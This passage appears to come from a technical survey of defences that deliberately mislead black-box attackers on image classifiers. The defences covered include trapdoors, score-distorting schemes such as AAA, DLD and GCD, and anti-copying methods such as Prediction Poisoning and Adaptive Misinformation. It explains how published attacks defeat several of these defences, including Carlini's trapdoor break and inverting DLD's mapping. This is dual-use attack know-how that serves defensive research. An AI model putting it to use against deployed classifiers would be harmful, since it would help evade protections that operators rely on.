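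The usual defense against the repetition test is to return the same answer every time the same picture is sent. Resending a picture then gets an attacker nothing new, but the errors become reproducible, which strengthens Feng and colleagues' objection. An attacker whose picture sets off the trigger can keep changing a pixel slightly to get new answers until one variant gets the wrong class they want. That variant will work on this interface until the operator changes the key.

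An operator could separate the answer from the action, for example by answering "permitted" while holding the post back. The attacker can check for this by looking for the post from another account. The operator could also lie in only one direction, never returning "permitted" for something the classifier computes as forbidden. The lies then don't let forbidden content through, but the attacker can trust every "permitted" answer and only has to check the others. Every deliberate wrong answer to an honest user also blocks permitted content.

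### Planted decoys

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, call their planted decoys trapdoors. The idea is to give attackers a weakness that is easier to find than the network's natural ones and to recognize any input that exploits it. Building the defence takes three steps:

1. For each class to be protected, choose a pattern, such as five small squares of random pixels at random positions. Blend it faintly into training pictures of other classes and label those pictures with the protected class.
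2. Train the network on these pictures along with the ordinary ones, so that adding the pattern to almost any picture produces the protected class.
3. Run many pictures with the pattern through the network and average the values in its last layer before the scores. This average is the trapdoor's signature.

For each query, the defence measures the cosine similarity between the query's values in that layer and the signature. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the defence flags the query as an attack.

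An attack that tries to get a cat classified as a dog searches for a small change that raises the score for "dog". The planted pattern is such a change, so the search tends to end there. Shan and colleagues prove that a change with nearly the same effect inside the network as the pattern will very probably make the classifier return the protected class. The defence relies on the converse, that successful attacks will resemble the pattern, which they acknowledge they haven't proved.

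The researchers tested the defence against attackers who didn't know about the trapdoors. They ran six attacks on four image datasets, with a trapdoor for every class. The defence detected at least 94% of the adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5%. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.04 percentage points, even for a face recognition network with 1,283 trapdoors.

Most of these attackers had the network's parameters. In one black-box test, the attackers queried a traffic sign classifier, trained a substitute on its outputs and used the substitute to build adversarial examples. The substitute inherited the trapdoor, and the defence caught over 95% of the examples at the same false positive rate. None of the six attacks was a label-only boundary search like HopSkipJump, which starts from a picture that already has a wrong class and moves towards the original, so it could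 reach the boundary far from the trapdoor.

Detecting an attack also has to change what the system does next. If the interface returns the decoy class and that answer triggers an action, the attacker has succeeded. If the interface rejects the query instead, the attacker learns that the system flagged it.

#### Carlini's partial break

*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes an attack on the trapdoor defence that took two and a half hours to develop. The attack uses the network's parameters. While the network still gives the right class, the attack pushes the picture towards a wrong one, in a direction that doesn't increase the similarity to the signature. Once the class is wrong, it reduces the similarity.

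At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught none of these adversarial examples. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random benign image, fell to 0.02. Guessing would give 0.5, so the detector usually scored adversarial examples as less suspicious than benign images.

The attacker doesn't need to know the signature either. Ordinary attacks tend to end in the trapdoor, so the attacker can run one on many images and average the values that the resulting images produce inside the network. That average estimates the signature well enough for the attacker to avoid it.

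The break covered only the basic version of the defence. In response, Shan and colleagues compared only a random subset of the values with the signature and planted several trapdoors per class. On MNIST, an attack that knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic version. Comparing a random 5% of the values reduced the success rate to about 40%, which they presented as a preliminary result.

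Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues then used a refined form of Carlini's method to attack a version of the trapdoor defense with random subsets on CIFAR-10 (*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, 2021). The reported attack success rate in the original tests was 2% for changes of up to 1% of the brightness range. The new attack succeeded 100% of the time when the detector flagged 5% of unaltered pictures, and 93% of the time when it flagged half of them. The developers of the trapdoors confirmed that the examples evaded their detector.

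Both breaks required the network's parameters, so they don't show that a black-box attacker can avoid trapdoors. Such an attacker could try Carlini's method on a substitute, which inherits the trapdoors and has internal values the attacker can read. Neither break included a test of whether the resulting examples would also evade the original detector. The 95% detection rate against substitutes is therefore evidence mainly about attackers who don't suspect a trapdoor.

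### Few recent tests

Few tests from 2025 and 2026 examine deliberately wrong hard labels. Liu and colleagues tested their 2026 label-only attack against adversarial training and Blacklight, but not against an interface that returns wrong classes. The 2026 defences by Fu and colleagues and by Javeri and colleagues are aimed at attackers who see scores, as is *Random Logit Scaling*.

The main figures for PredCoin still come from its developers in 2021. They trained its trigger on HopSkipJump's queries and allowed each attack up to 50,000 queries. Newer attacks often succeed within 50 queries. It's unclear whether the trigger would recognize those queries, or whether a few misleading labels would be enough to stop the attacks.

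## Can the scores mislead while the top label stays correct?

If an interface returns scores as well as a class, the operator can alter the scores and leave the top class unchanged. The altered scores can mislead an attacker, while honest users who need only the class lose nothing. A deliberately wrong class, by contrast, harms every honest user who receives it.

A network first computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Score-based attackers try to push the margin loss below zero:

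L(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), over all classes k other than y

Here f_k(x) is the score of class k, and y is the original class. The losses below use logits unless stated otherwise. An attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute the margin, because the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Fu and colleagues distinguish between the true loss, calculated from the network's own scores, and the observed loss, which the attacker calculates from the scores the interface returns. A defence can mislead a random-search attack such as Square Attack by making the observed loss rise when the true loss falls.

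### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

If an operator reversed the loss completely, the classifier would seem least sure about the clearest pictures, and its scores would be useless. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, instead divide the loss into intervals of length τ and reverse it only within each interval. If a is the midpoint of the interval that contains the true loss L, the linear version of their defence, AAA, aims for an observed loss of

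a − α(L − a)

They set τ to 6 and α to 1. The first interval then runs from 0 to 6, so a true loss of 4.5 becomes 1.5, and a true loss of 1.5 becomes 4.5.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and an attacker changes a picture of a cat so that it moves towards the boundary with "dog". The logits change from 4.5, 0 and −1 to 3.5, 2 and −1, respectively. We assume for simplicity that the operator changes only the logit for "cat".

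| Scores | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, before the step | 98.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 4.5 |
| True, after the step | 81.0% | 18.1% | 0.9% | 1.5 |
| Returned, before the step | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% | 1.5 |
| Returned, after the step | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 4.5 |

The top class is "cat" in every row. The step brought the attacker closer to an adversarial example, but the returned scores make it look like a mistake, so a random-search attacker discards it.

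The real AAA adjusts all the logits, because it also tries to give honest users accurate confidence. It minimizes

|observed loss − target loss| + β × |returned confidence − calibrated confidence|

A well-calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, for example. AAA gets the calibrated confidence by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant that the operator tunes in advance. The whole adjustment raised the time per image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

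On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.84% with AAA and 94.78% without it. Chen and colleagues ran Square Attack for 2,500 queries, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Accuracy fell to 0.09% without a defence, 67.44% with adversarial training and 80.59% with AAA. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, one network kept 62.51% accuracy with AAA and 9.25% without it.

#### Attackers who change direction

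An attacker who suspects a reversed loss can keep only the changes that raise it. When Chen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the linear version's accuracy after 100 queries dropped from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore proposed a second version, AAA-sine, whose observed loss follows a wave around the true loss, rising in some parts of each interval and falling in others. Neither a reversed search nor one that tried both directions pushed accuracy below 76.41%, but these attackers also had only 100 queries.

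Fu and colleagues found that any stretch of the wave in this design misleads either an attacker who is lowering the loss or one who is raising it, but not both. Their attacker lowers the observed loss until 23 attempts in a row fail to make progress, then raises it until the search stalls again, and keeps alternating. On ImageNet, this reduced the accuracy of a network with AAA-sine to 36.8%, compared with 52.4% under the standard attack. With the linear version, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 22.2%.

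*Random Logit Scaling* presents nearly the same method as the Pendulum attack. On CIFAR-10, this method raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%. However, successful attacks then took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115, so AAA-sine still greatly slowed attackers who relied on scores.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues' own defence, DLD, replaces the wave with a broken line. It also uses intervals of length τ = 6. If b is the bottom of an interval and r is how far the true loss lies above b, the observed loss is on one of two branches:

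- upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)r
- lower branch: b + hτ − hr

The defence uses h = 0.3. It cuts each interval into 50 thin slices and alternates between an upper and a lower branch from one slice to the next. As the true loss rises, the observed loss rises on the upper branch and falls on the lower one, so each interval looks like a "<" drawn with dashes on a graph.

In the cat example, the true loss of 4.5 is on the lower branch, so the attacker sees 0.45. The step reduces the true loss to 1.5, which is on the upper branch, so the attacker sees 2.85 and the step again looks like a mistake. If the true loss had started at 4.38, one slice further down, the attacker would have seen 4.87 and the same step would have looked like progress.

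The lower branch can trap an attacker who is lowering the loss. Once the attacker accepts a picture there, every better picture in the same interval has a higher observed loss, so the attacker can escape only by reaching the next interval in a single step.

Fu and colleagues prove a limit for a variant that chooses the branch at random for each query, taking the upper one with probability p. They assume that the original picture has a true loss of at least τ and that one step of the attack changes the loss by less than ε. To cross the last interval, the attacker must then land on the upper branch at least ⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋ times in a row, where the brackets mean rounding down. Even with unlimited queries, the standard attack therefore succeeds with a probability of at most

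p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

For p = ½, τ = 6 and ε = 1, this is 1/32, or about 3%. With one network in their tests, the standard Square Attack succeeded against this variant on about 30% of images. The assumptions evidently don't hold for many real attacks, perhaps because Square Attack's steps are too large.

Under a second theorem, an attacker who alternates directions must switch at least 2⌊(τ − 2ε)/ε⌋ × p(1 − p) times on average. With the same numbers, that minimum is two. Two switches, each after 23 failed attempts, would use only 46 of the 2,500 queries allowed in the tests, so the evidence that the defense works against this attacker has to come from the experiments.

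The random variant is only a tool for the proofs. An attacker can repeat a query until two different answers appear and use the larger one, which is always on the upper branch. With p = ½ this takes three queries on average, though Fu and colleagues say five. The version they recommend always gives the same answer to the same picture.

#### Undoing the mapping

The recommended version has its own weakness. An attacker who knows τ and h can recover the true loss, because within an interval, observed losses from the lower branch never exceed b + hτ and those from the upper branch never fall below it. In the example, this boundary is 1.8. An observed loss of 0.45 is below it and so comes from the lower branch, which gives a true loss of (1.8 − 0.45)/0.3 = 4.5. An observed loss of 2.85 is above it, so the true loss is (2.85 − 1.8)/0.7 = 1.5. The attacker can then run Square Attack on the recovered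 losses as if there were no defence.

Even if the operator keeps τ and h secret, the attacker could send a series of slightly different pictures and look for values of τ and h that make the recovered loss change smoothly. Fu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who inverts the mapping.

#### Results against four tactics

Their tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that WideResNet-50, an image network, had classified correctly. The attacker had 2,500 queries and could change each pixel by up to 5% of its range. The table gives the network's remaining accuracy.

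| Attacker's tactic | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Square Attack | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Alternate directions | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accept a worse picture half the time | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

DLD's lowest accuracy, 60.9%, is far above the lowest for either version of AAA, and the same was true for two other networks. That figure comes from simulated annealing, in which the attacker sometimes accepts a higher observed loss, but less often as the attack goes on. This tactic also left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, so it is a poor attack even without DLD, and the 60.9% is weak evidence of how DLD would hold up against a good attack designed for it. Fu and colleagues call their result a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing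 its strategy, but that holds only among the tactics and defences they tried.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA's target loss and DLD's observed loss depend only on the true loss. GCD, the October 2026 defence by Javeri and colleagues, also takes into account how the network responds to each pixel. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the pixels raises the loss fastest. GCD chooses probabilities that make an attacker's estimate of the gradient differ as much as possible from the true one.

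In this defence, the loss is the highest probability minus the second-highest. For each query, GCD works like this:

1. Compute the true probabilities ŷ and the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each logit changes with each pixel.
2. Compute the target direction −JᵀJ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the true loss with respect to the logits. A returned loss with this gradient would rise where the true loss falls.
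3. Search for probabilities ỹ whose gradient is as close as possible to the target direction, subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ. The left side is the sum of the changes to all the probabilities, ignoring their signs, and ξ is 0.5.
4. Rescale ỹ so that it adds up to 1. If the top class has changed, swap its score with that of the true top class.

Step 3 uses the approximation that the altered logits respond to the pixels in the same way as the real ones. For ImageNet, GCD optimizes only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time. The defence adds about 15% to the time per query.

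Javeri and colleagues tested four attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with up to 1,000 queries per image. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The "random scaling" column shows results for the defence from *Random Logit Scaling*, which multiplies all logits by a new random number for each query.

| Attack | No defence | AAA-sine | Random scaling | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 43.4% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
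| SignHunter | 99.0% | 32.1% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandits | 98.0% | 38.1% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| BruSLe | 79.8% | 66.8% | 51.8% | 38.6% |

The first three attacks could change every pixel by up to 5% of its range. BruSLe could change only a few pixels, but by any amount.

Clean accuracy didn't change. Square Attack's successes against GCD took only 11 queries on average, so most of those images changed class after a few random attempts, before the scores could have guided the search very far, and altered scores can't prevent that. GCD also wasn't always the best defence. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images with GCD and 26.7% with AAA-sine.

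#### The angle between the two directions

The theory behind GCD uses the angle θ between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the returned scores. A random search with very small steps wrongly keeps or discards at least about θ/180° of the changes it tries. Many of the angles measured on ImageNet were near 50°, which gives an error rate of at least about 28%. The theorem subtracts a correction from this bound that grows with the step size and the number of pixels, so it may guarantee nothing for Square Attack's large steps.

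Another theorem concerns attackers who estimate the gradient. The confusion term slows them only when it is negative, which requires an average angle above about 90°. Javeri and colleagues report angles from 24.5° to 84.4° for ImageNet, so the false direction still pointed partly the right way.

They argue that GCD works better than AAA because it keeps the angle large throughout the attack. On CIFAR-10, the average angle stayed around 25° to 28° with GCD but soon settled at 8° to 10° with AAA. By the same formula, angles that small would make only about 5% of decisions wrong, yet AAA more than halved Square Attack's success rate. The angle therefore seems to leave out much of what misleads an attacker.

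#### Adaptive tests

Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. The one that averages ten answers to each query succeeded against GCD on 24.0% of images, and the other, Pendulum, succeeded on 30.1%. The more successful of the two reached 36.2% against random scaling and 40.5% against AAA.

Both did worse against GCD than the standard attack, which had reached 33.8%. That isn't surprising, because averaging removes randomness, which GCD doesn't have, and Pendulum exploits the wave in AAA-sine. These tests show that attacks on other defences don't carry over to GCD, but an attack designed for GCD might do better.

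### Attackers who use only labels

All these defences return the true top class, so they don't hinder an attacker who ignores the scores and uses only the label. Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that such label-only attacks were too slow to matter much. They ran one, RamBo, against an undefended CIFAR-10 network for 2,500 queries. When they capped the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, measured over all pixels, at 1.5, accuracy stayed at 94.1%, while the score-based Square Attack reduced it to 0.3%. But at a cap of 2.5, RamBo reduced accuracy to 10.4%.

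Label-only attacks have since become much faster. The one by Liu and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 on 92% of images within 500 queries. Javeri and colleagues tested Square Attack on the same type of network, with the same limit on how much each image could be changed, and it succeeded on 47% of images within 1,000 queries when AAA altered the scores. The two teams used different samples of images, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an attacker who meets AAA should ignore the scores.

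Defences that alter the scores but keep the top label correct can't make an attack harder than the best label-only attack. An operator can get the same protection by returning no scores, so these defences are worthwhile only if the altered scores are still useful to honest users.

### What happens to honest users' probabilities

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a classifier's mean confidence and its accuracy across groups of images with similar confidence. Chen and colleagues found that the linear version of AAA reduced this error from 3.52 to 2.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from 5.42 to 4.30 on ImageNet with WideResNet-50. *Random Logit Scaling* also reports an improvement with AAA-sine on CIFAR-10, from 2.68 to 2.20.

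However, AAA includes temperature scaling, which the undefended networks in Chen and colleagues' comparison lacked. An operator can use temperature scaling without AAA, so these figures don't show that misleading attackers improves calibration.

A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee useful scores. In *Random Logit Scaling*, the widest setting multiplies the logits by a random number between 0.5 and 1,000, which pushes the confidence close to 100% for almost every image. The calibration error was 4.48 points, almost the same as the network's error rate of 4.47%. An interface that always reported 100% confidence would have nearly the same calibration error, but its scores wouldn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

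Fu and colleagues didn't measure DLD's calibration error. They point out that the observed loss never differs from the true loss by more than τ, but a τ of 6 allows very large distortions. A clear picture with a true loss of 5.9 is on the lower branch and gets an observed loss of 0.03. If only one other class is plausible, confidence in the top label falls from 99.7% to 51%. For a nearly tied picture with a true loss of 0.1, it rises from 52% to 87%. A user who sends low-confidence cases to a person would therefore send the clear picture and accept the nearly tied one.

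For GCD, Javeri and colleagues measured how far the returned probabilities were from the true ones on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, but they did not measure the calibration error. The changes to each picture's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.33 for random scaling. For example, turning 95% for one class and 5% for another into 66% and 34% is a total change of 0.58. The average is above the limit of 0.5 in step 3, probably because the rescaling and the swap come after that step.

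*Random Logit Scaling* notes that such distortion matters in medical decisions, which should rest on high-confidence outputs, and in detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which often relies on the gap between the top two scores. It also matters for services that act automatically above a confidence threshold. An operator can apply the threshold to the true scores before altering them, but customers who set their own thresholds have only the altered scores.

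## Do wrong answers stop an attacker from copying the model?

When an attacker searches for an adversarial example, one wrong label early on can send the search in the wrong direction. To copy a model, an attacker instead trains a substitute on tens of thousands of answers. No single answer matters much, so the attacker doesn't need to find out whether a particular one is false. But if a large share of the answers are wrong, the copy will be less accurate, including on images the attacker never sent.

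That share is smaller for consistent errors than for random ones. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the interface replaces a share p of its "cat" labels with one of the other nine classes at random. Each wrong class gets p/9 of the labels, so "cat" stays the most common label until p reaches 90%, and a substitute trained on enough pictures can still learn to recognize cats. If the interface always replaces "cat" with "dog", the substitute learns the wrong class once p exceeds 50%.

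### Copying with ordinary pictures

Most tests of these defences use Knockoff Nets, an attack from 2018. The attacker queries the classifier with existing pictures, which don't have to show anything it was built to recognize. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz ran this attack with 50,000 queries per classifier in *Prediction Poisoning* (2019). Without a defence, the copy of an MNIST classifier was 99.1% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the original. On CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the copy reached 65.1% and the original 80.4%.

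When the attacker saw only the top label and not the scores, the copy's accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, an easy task, but by 23.4 points on CUB200. A defence that always returns the true top label therefore still gives attackers most of what they need to copy the model, at least when there are few classes. The defences below return a wrong top label for some queries.

### Adaptive Misinformation

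A copier who lacks the original training data has to send something else, and those images tend to be out-of-distribution. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, built a defence on this observation. It answers truthfully when an input looks like the training data and wrongly when it doesn't. It has four parts:

1. A threshold. If the classifier's highest score, y_max, is above a threshold τ, the defence treats the input as ordinary.
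2. Outlier exposure. Networks can be confident about unfamiliar images, which would defeat the threshold. The operator therefore also trains the classifier f on a set of unrelated images, with equal scores for all classes as the target.
3. A misinformation model. The operator trains a second network, f̂, on the ordinary images with the reverse cross-entropy loss, −log(1 − f̂_y(x)), where f̂_y(x) is its score for the true class. The loss is near 0 when the true class gets almost no score and grows without limit as that score approaches 1, so f̂ learns to avoid the right answer.
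4. A switch. The interface returns (1 − α)f(x) + αf̂(x), where α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ))).

The switch between the two networks is nearly abrupt because Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000. If τ is 0.9, α rises from 0.7% at a confidence of 0.905 to 99.3% at 0.895. Almost every query therefore gets the answer of one network or the other.

Since f̂ is a fixed network, it always gives the same picture the same wrong answer, so repeating a query doesn't expose the error. Similar pictures will usually get similar wrong answers.

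The most striking result is for Flowers-17, a set of 1,360 photographs of 17 kinds of flowers. The Knockoff Nets copy was 14.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% when Prediction Poisoning protected the classifier. Guessing would give about 6%. The classifier itself was about 91% accurate with either defence and 98.2% accurate without one, so either defence lowered accuracy for honest users by about 7 points. The paper's summary gives a loss of less than 0.5% for honest users, but that can't refer to the 14.3% result.

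Kariyappa and Qureshi discuss adaptive attackers but didn't test any. An attacker who sees the scores could train only on confident answers, since f answers only when its confidence is above the threshold τ. Kariyappa and Qureshi say the operator can counter this by adjusting the scores of either network until both look equally confident. An attacker could also try to copy the whole system, including the defence, but they expect this to take far more queries.

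### Prediction Poisoning

Orekondy and colleagues' own defence has no trigger. It alters every answer by a limited amount, according to the formula

y′ = (1 − α)f(x) + αη

where η is a set of misleading scores and α is their weight. The defence chooses η to disrupt the attacker's training. At each training step, a network changes its parameters in the direction that best fits the answer it was given, and η should turn that direction as far as possible from the true one:

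1. The operator can't see the attacker's network, so the defence uses a surrogate, a network with fixed random parameters.
2. It computes the direction in which the true answer would move the surrogate's parameters.
3. For each class, it computes the direction that an answer of 100% for that class would cause.
4. It takes the class whose direction differs most from the true one as η, and makes α as large as the limit on the total change to the scores allows.

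Suppose the true scores are 90% for "cat", 8% for "dog" and 2% for "fox", and the defence picks "fox". With α = 0.4, it returns 54%, 4.8% and 41.2%. The top class is still "cat", and its score is still 11 times that of "dog". With α = 0.6, it returns 36%, 3.2% and 60.8%. An honest user now gets the wrong class, but the attacker's substitute still trains on the 36% score for "cat".

Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that the poisoned scores leak information because they are correlated with the true ones. A substitute trained on thousands of them learns from the true scores as well as the poison. On MNIST and Flowers-17, they raised α until the defended classifier got every image wrong, and the copies were still close to 50% accurate. Their misinformation model avoids this because its answer doesn't mix in the true one.

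At lower settings, Prediction Poisoning did well in its developers' tests. On MNIST, the classifier lost less than 1 point of accuracy, while the Knockoff Nets copy's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 69.8%. On CUB200, the classifier lost 2 points and the copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%. Choosing η at random worked poorly, so computing it does help.

Orekondy and colleagues also measured how far the poison turns the training steps, this time with full knowledge of the attacker's network. On CIFAR-10, at settings that kept the classifier within 10% of its normal accuracy, the poison turned the steps by about 25° on average. A step that is 25° off still goes 91% as far in the right direction, so the poison mostly slows training instead of reversing it.

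The attacker's best response was to throw away the scores and train on the top label alone. This restored the copy's accuracy, in the best case fully, against a variant of the defence that never changes the top label. Against the main version, the copy stayed 9 points less accurate than with no defence. Sending each image several times didn't help.

### A copy that tolerates wrong labels

*Black-Box Dissector* (Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a copying attack that needs only hard labels. The attacker starts with a Knockoff-style copy and improves it in two ways:

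- Erasing. The attacker finds the part of a picture that the substitute relies on for its top class, covers it with random pixels and queries the result. If the label changes, the attacker learns which other class the picture resembles, which a single hard label doesn't reveal.
- Self-distillation. The attacker covers random parts of new pictures, averages the substitute's own scores over several such versions and uses the averages as extra training answers. These cost no queries, and they keep the substitute from memorizing individual wrong labels.

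The researchers tried the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by each of the two defences. The attacker had 30,000 queries and used images from ImageNet for them. A higher threshold means a stronger defence.

| Defence and threshold | Defended classifier | Knockoff Nets copy | Black-Box Dissector copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56% | 74.44% | 80.47% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, 0.5 | 91.23% | 74.13% | 79.95% |
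| Adaptive Misinformation, 0.7 | 89.10% | 73.61% | 78.25% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, 0.9 | 85.14% | 54.98% | 74.40% |
| Prediction Poisoning, 0.5 | 91.56% | 71.83% | 80.01% |
| Prediction Poisoning, 0.8 | 89.45% | 58.01% | 79.23% |

Against this attack, both defences lowered the classifier's accuracy for honest users more than they lowered the copy's. Adaptive Misinformation at its strongest setting reduced the copy's accuracy by 6.1 points and the classifier's by 6.4. Prediction Poisoning at 0.8 reduced them by 1.2 and 2.1 points. Both defences did much better against plain Knockoff Nets at the same settings, where the copy lost 19.5 points under Adaptive Misinformation and 16.4 under Prediction Poisoning.

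Self-distillation explains much of the difference. Against Adaptive Misinformation at 0.9, the new attack's copy was 61.81% accurate without self-distillation, 12.6 points lower than with it. The extra training answers reduce the influence of each false answer, although the attacker never identifies which answers are false.

This is strong evidence against both defences on CIFAR-10. However, *Black-Box Dissector* describes Adaptive Misinformation's detector as a threshold on the highest score and doesn't mention outlier exposure, so the version it tested may have been weaker than the original. The tests also don't include Flowers-17, where the original result was strongest.

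### Gradient redirection

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, improved on Prediction Poisoning by choosing the direction in which the attacker's training should go wrong. Let y be the true scores, ỹ the returned ones and z the chosen direction. Let G be a table that shows how each class's score would move the attacker's parameters. The defence solves

maximize ⟨Gᵀỹ, z⟩ subject to ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ ε

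where ỹ must also be a valid set of probabilities. The first expression measures how far the answer pushes the attacker's parameters in direction z. The second limits the total change to the scores.

To solve this, the defence ranks the classes by how much each pushes towards z. It adds ε/2 to the score of the highest-ranked class and takes the same amount from the others, starting with the lowest-ranked. Suppose the scores are again 90% for "cat", 8% for "dog" and 2% for "fox", ε is 0.4, and the ranking from highest to lowest is fox, cat, dog. "Fox" gains 20 points. "Dog" has only 8 to lose, so the other 12 come from "cat", and the interface returns 78% for "cat", 0% for "dog" and 22% for "fox". Mazeika and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure gives the best possible answer. For each query, it adds roughly as much computation as three more passes through a network, while Prediction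 Poisoning needs a computation for every class.

They also use the same target direction z for every query, so the errors add up over many training steps. If each answer had its own direction, the errors could partly cancel out, which is how attackers get rid of random noise.

The surrogate is better too, because the defence trains it on the attacker's queries. This training requires knowing which queries are the attacker's, and in the experiments, the attacker was assumed to send them all before training began. A real service would have to keep updating the surrogate on mixed traffic, so the published figures may be somewhat optimistic.

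### Attackers with realistic data

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the assumption behind Adaptive Misinformation. Some of their attackers sent unrelated pictures. For example, they sent a CIFAR-10 classifier images from CIFAR-100, which show 100 other kinds of things. Others sent ImageNet pictures of the kinds of things the classifier recognizes. The table shows how many percentage points each defence added to the copy's error rate at settings that reduced accuracy for honest users by 2 points.

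| Classifier | Attacker's pictures | Copy's error, no defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Prediction Poisoning | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | unrelated | 10.2% | +4.1 | +7.8 | +10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | related | 9.0% | +2.9 | +7.4 | +12.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | unrelated | 44.5% | +6.5 | +9.1 | +14.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | related | 35.5% | +5.1 | +11.3 | +12.1 |
| CUB200 | unrelated | 41.3% | +29.3 | +16.4 | +19.4 |
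| CUB200 | related | 40.3% | +18.3 | +12.0 | +16.1 |

Adaptive Misinformation lost between 22% and 38% of its effect when the attacker had related pictures. It was still the best of the three defences on CUB200, perhaps because few of ImageNet's birds belong to the 200 species in that dataset. The other two defences don't depend on the attacker lacking related pictures, and such pictures sometimes made them more effective.

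Even so, copying remained worthwhile against every defence in the table. Against gradient redirection, a CIFAR-10 copy trained on related pictures was still 78.5% accurate. The defence also distorts the scores that honest users receive, and when it could change them by a total of only 0.2 on average, it added just 1.1 percentage points to that copy's error. Copiers who trained on the top label alone started with a higher error, but their error rose less as the defence became more aggressive.

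Related pictures are also easy to get. Mazeika and colleagues found 183,763 ImageNet pictures that match the classes of CIFAR-10, about 15% of the collection. The attacker in *Black-Box Dissector* drew on the same collection, so many of those queries were probably not out-of-distribution. That may be another reason the attack did so well.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, argue that an attacker with enough data like the model's training data has no need to copy the model, because they could train a comparable one themselves. That is true if the data has labels. But an attacker with a million unlabelled photographs of birds still needs the species identified, and can pay for queries to the classifier instead of hiring an expert.

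More recent attackers can also generate their data. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) tested attackers who saw only labels and had the original data, other data from the same domain, or imitations of such data from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Against two defences that change a small fraction of labels, the copy lost no more than 1% of its performance in most cases. Neither defence was Adaptive Misinformation or gradient redirection, so the result is little evidence about stronger misdirection. But it does show that an operator who can tolerate only a few wrong labels gets almost no protection from them.

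#### When copiers and honest users send the same inputs

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) analyses the extreme case in which attackers and honest users draw inputs from the same distribution. Its main results concern models that predict a number instead of a class. Let U be the average squared error that the defence adds to honest users' answers, n the number of queries and d the number of input features.

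Suppose the attacker predicts each new value by averaging the answers to the nearest queries, and the true function doesn't change too abruptly. Let U be the mean squared error in the answers honest users get, n the number of queries the attacker sends, and d the number of input dimensions. If the defence adds independent random noise to each answer, the copy's squared error is of the order (U/n)^(2/(d+2)), which falls towards zero as the attacker sends more queries. If it adds the same offset to every answer, the copy stays roughly as wrong as the answers honest users get, with a squared error of the order of U, however many queries the attacker sends. No defence can do better against this attacker, apart from a constant factor.

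An operator who knows how the attacker learns can do much better. If the attacker fits polynomials and picks the degree automatically, errors designed for that method can make the procedure choose too high a degree. The copy's error can then exceed U by a factor that grows without limit as n increases. But the operator seldom knows the attacker's method, and these proofs don't cover deep image classifiers.

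### Judging the account instead of the query

A single threshold on confidence is a poor way to recognize copiers. Mei and colleagues set one that accepted 95% of honest queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, but it also accepted 34% of an attacker's CIFAR-100 pictures. That share rose to 58% when the honest users' pictures showed CIFAR-10's classes but came from a different collection. PRADA, an older detector that examines the distances between an account's queries, accepted 96% of the attacker's pictures in the first test. Like SEAT, it is designed to detect queries built from one another, and Knockoff Nets doesn't send such queries.

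Their own defence, D-ADD, compares an account's recent queries as a group with the training data:

1. It keeps the network's internal description of the account's last 16 or 32 queries, and first moves each description slightly towards the centres of the classes it resembles. This helps honest users whose pictures differ in background or resolution.
2. It groups the descriptions by predicted class and measures how far each group's average and spread are from those of the training images in that class.
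3. It adds up these distances, weighted by the size of each group.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, the interface returns a random label.

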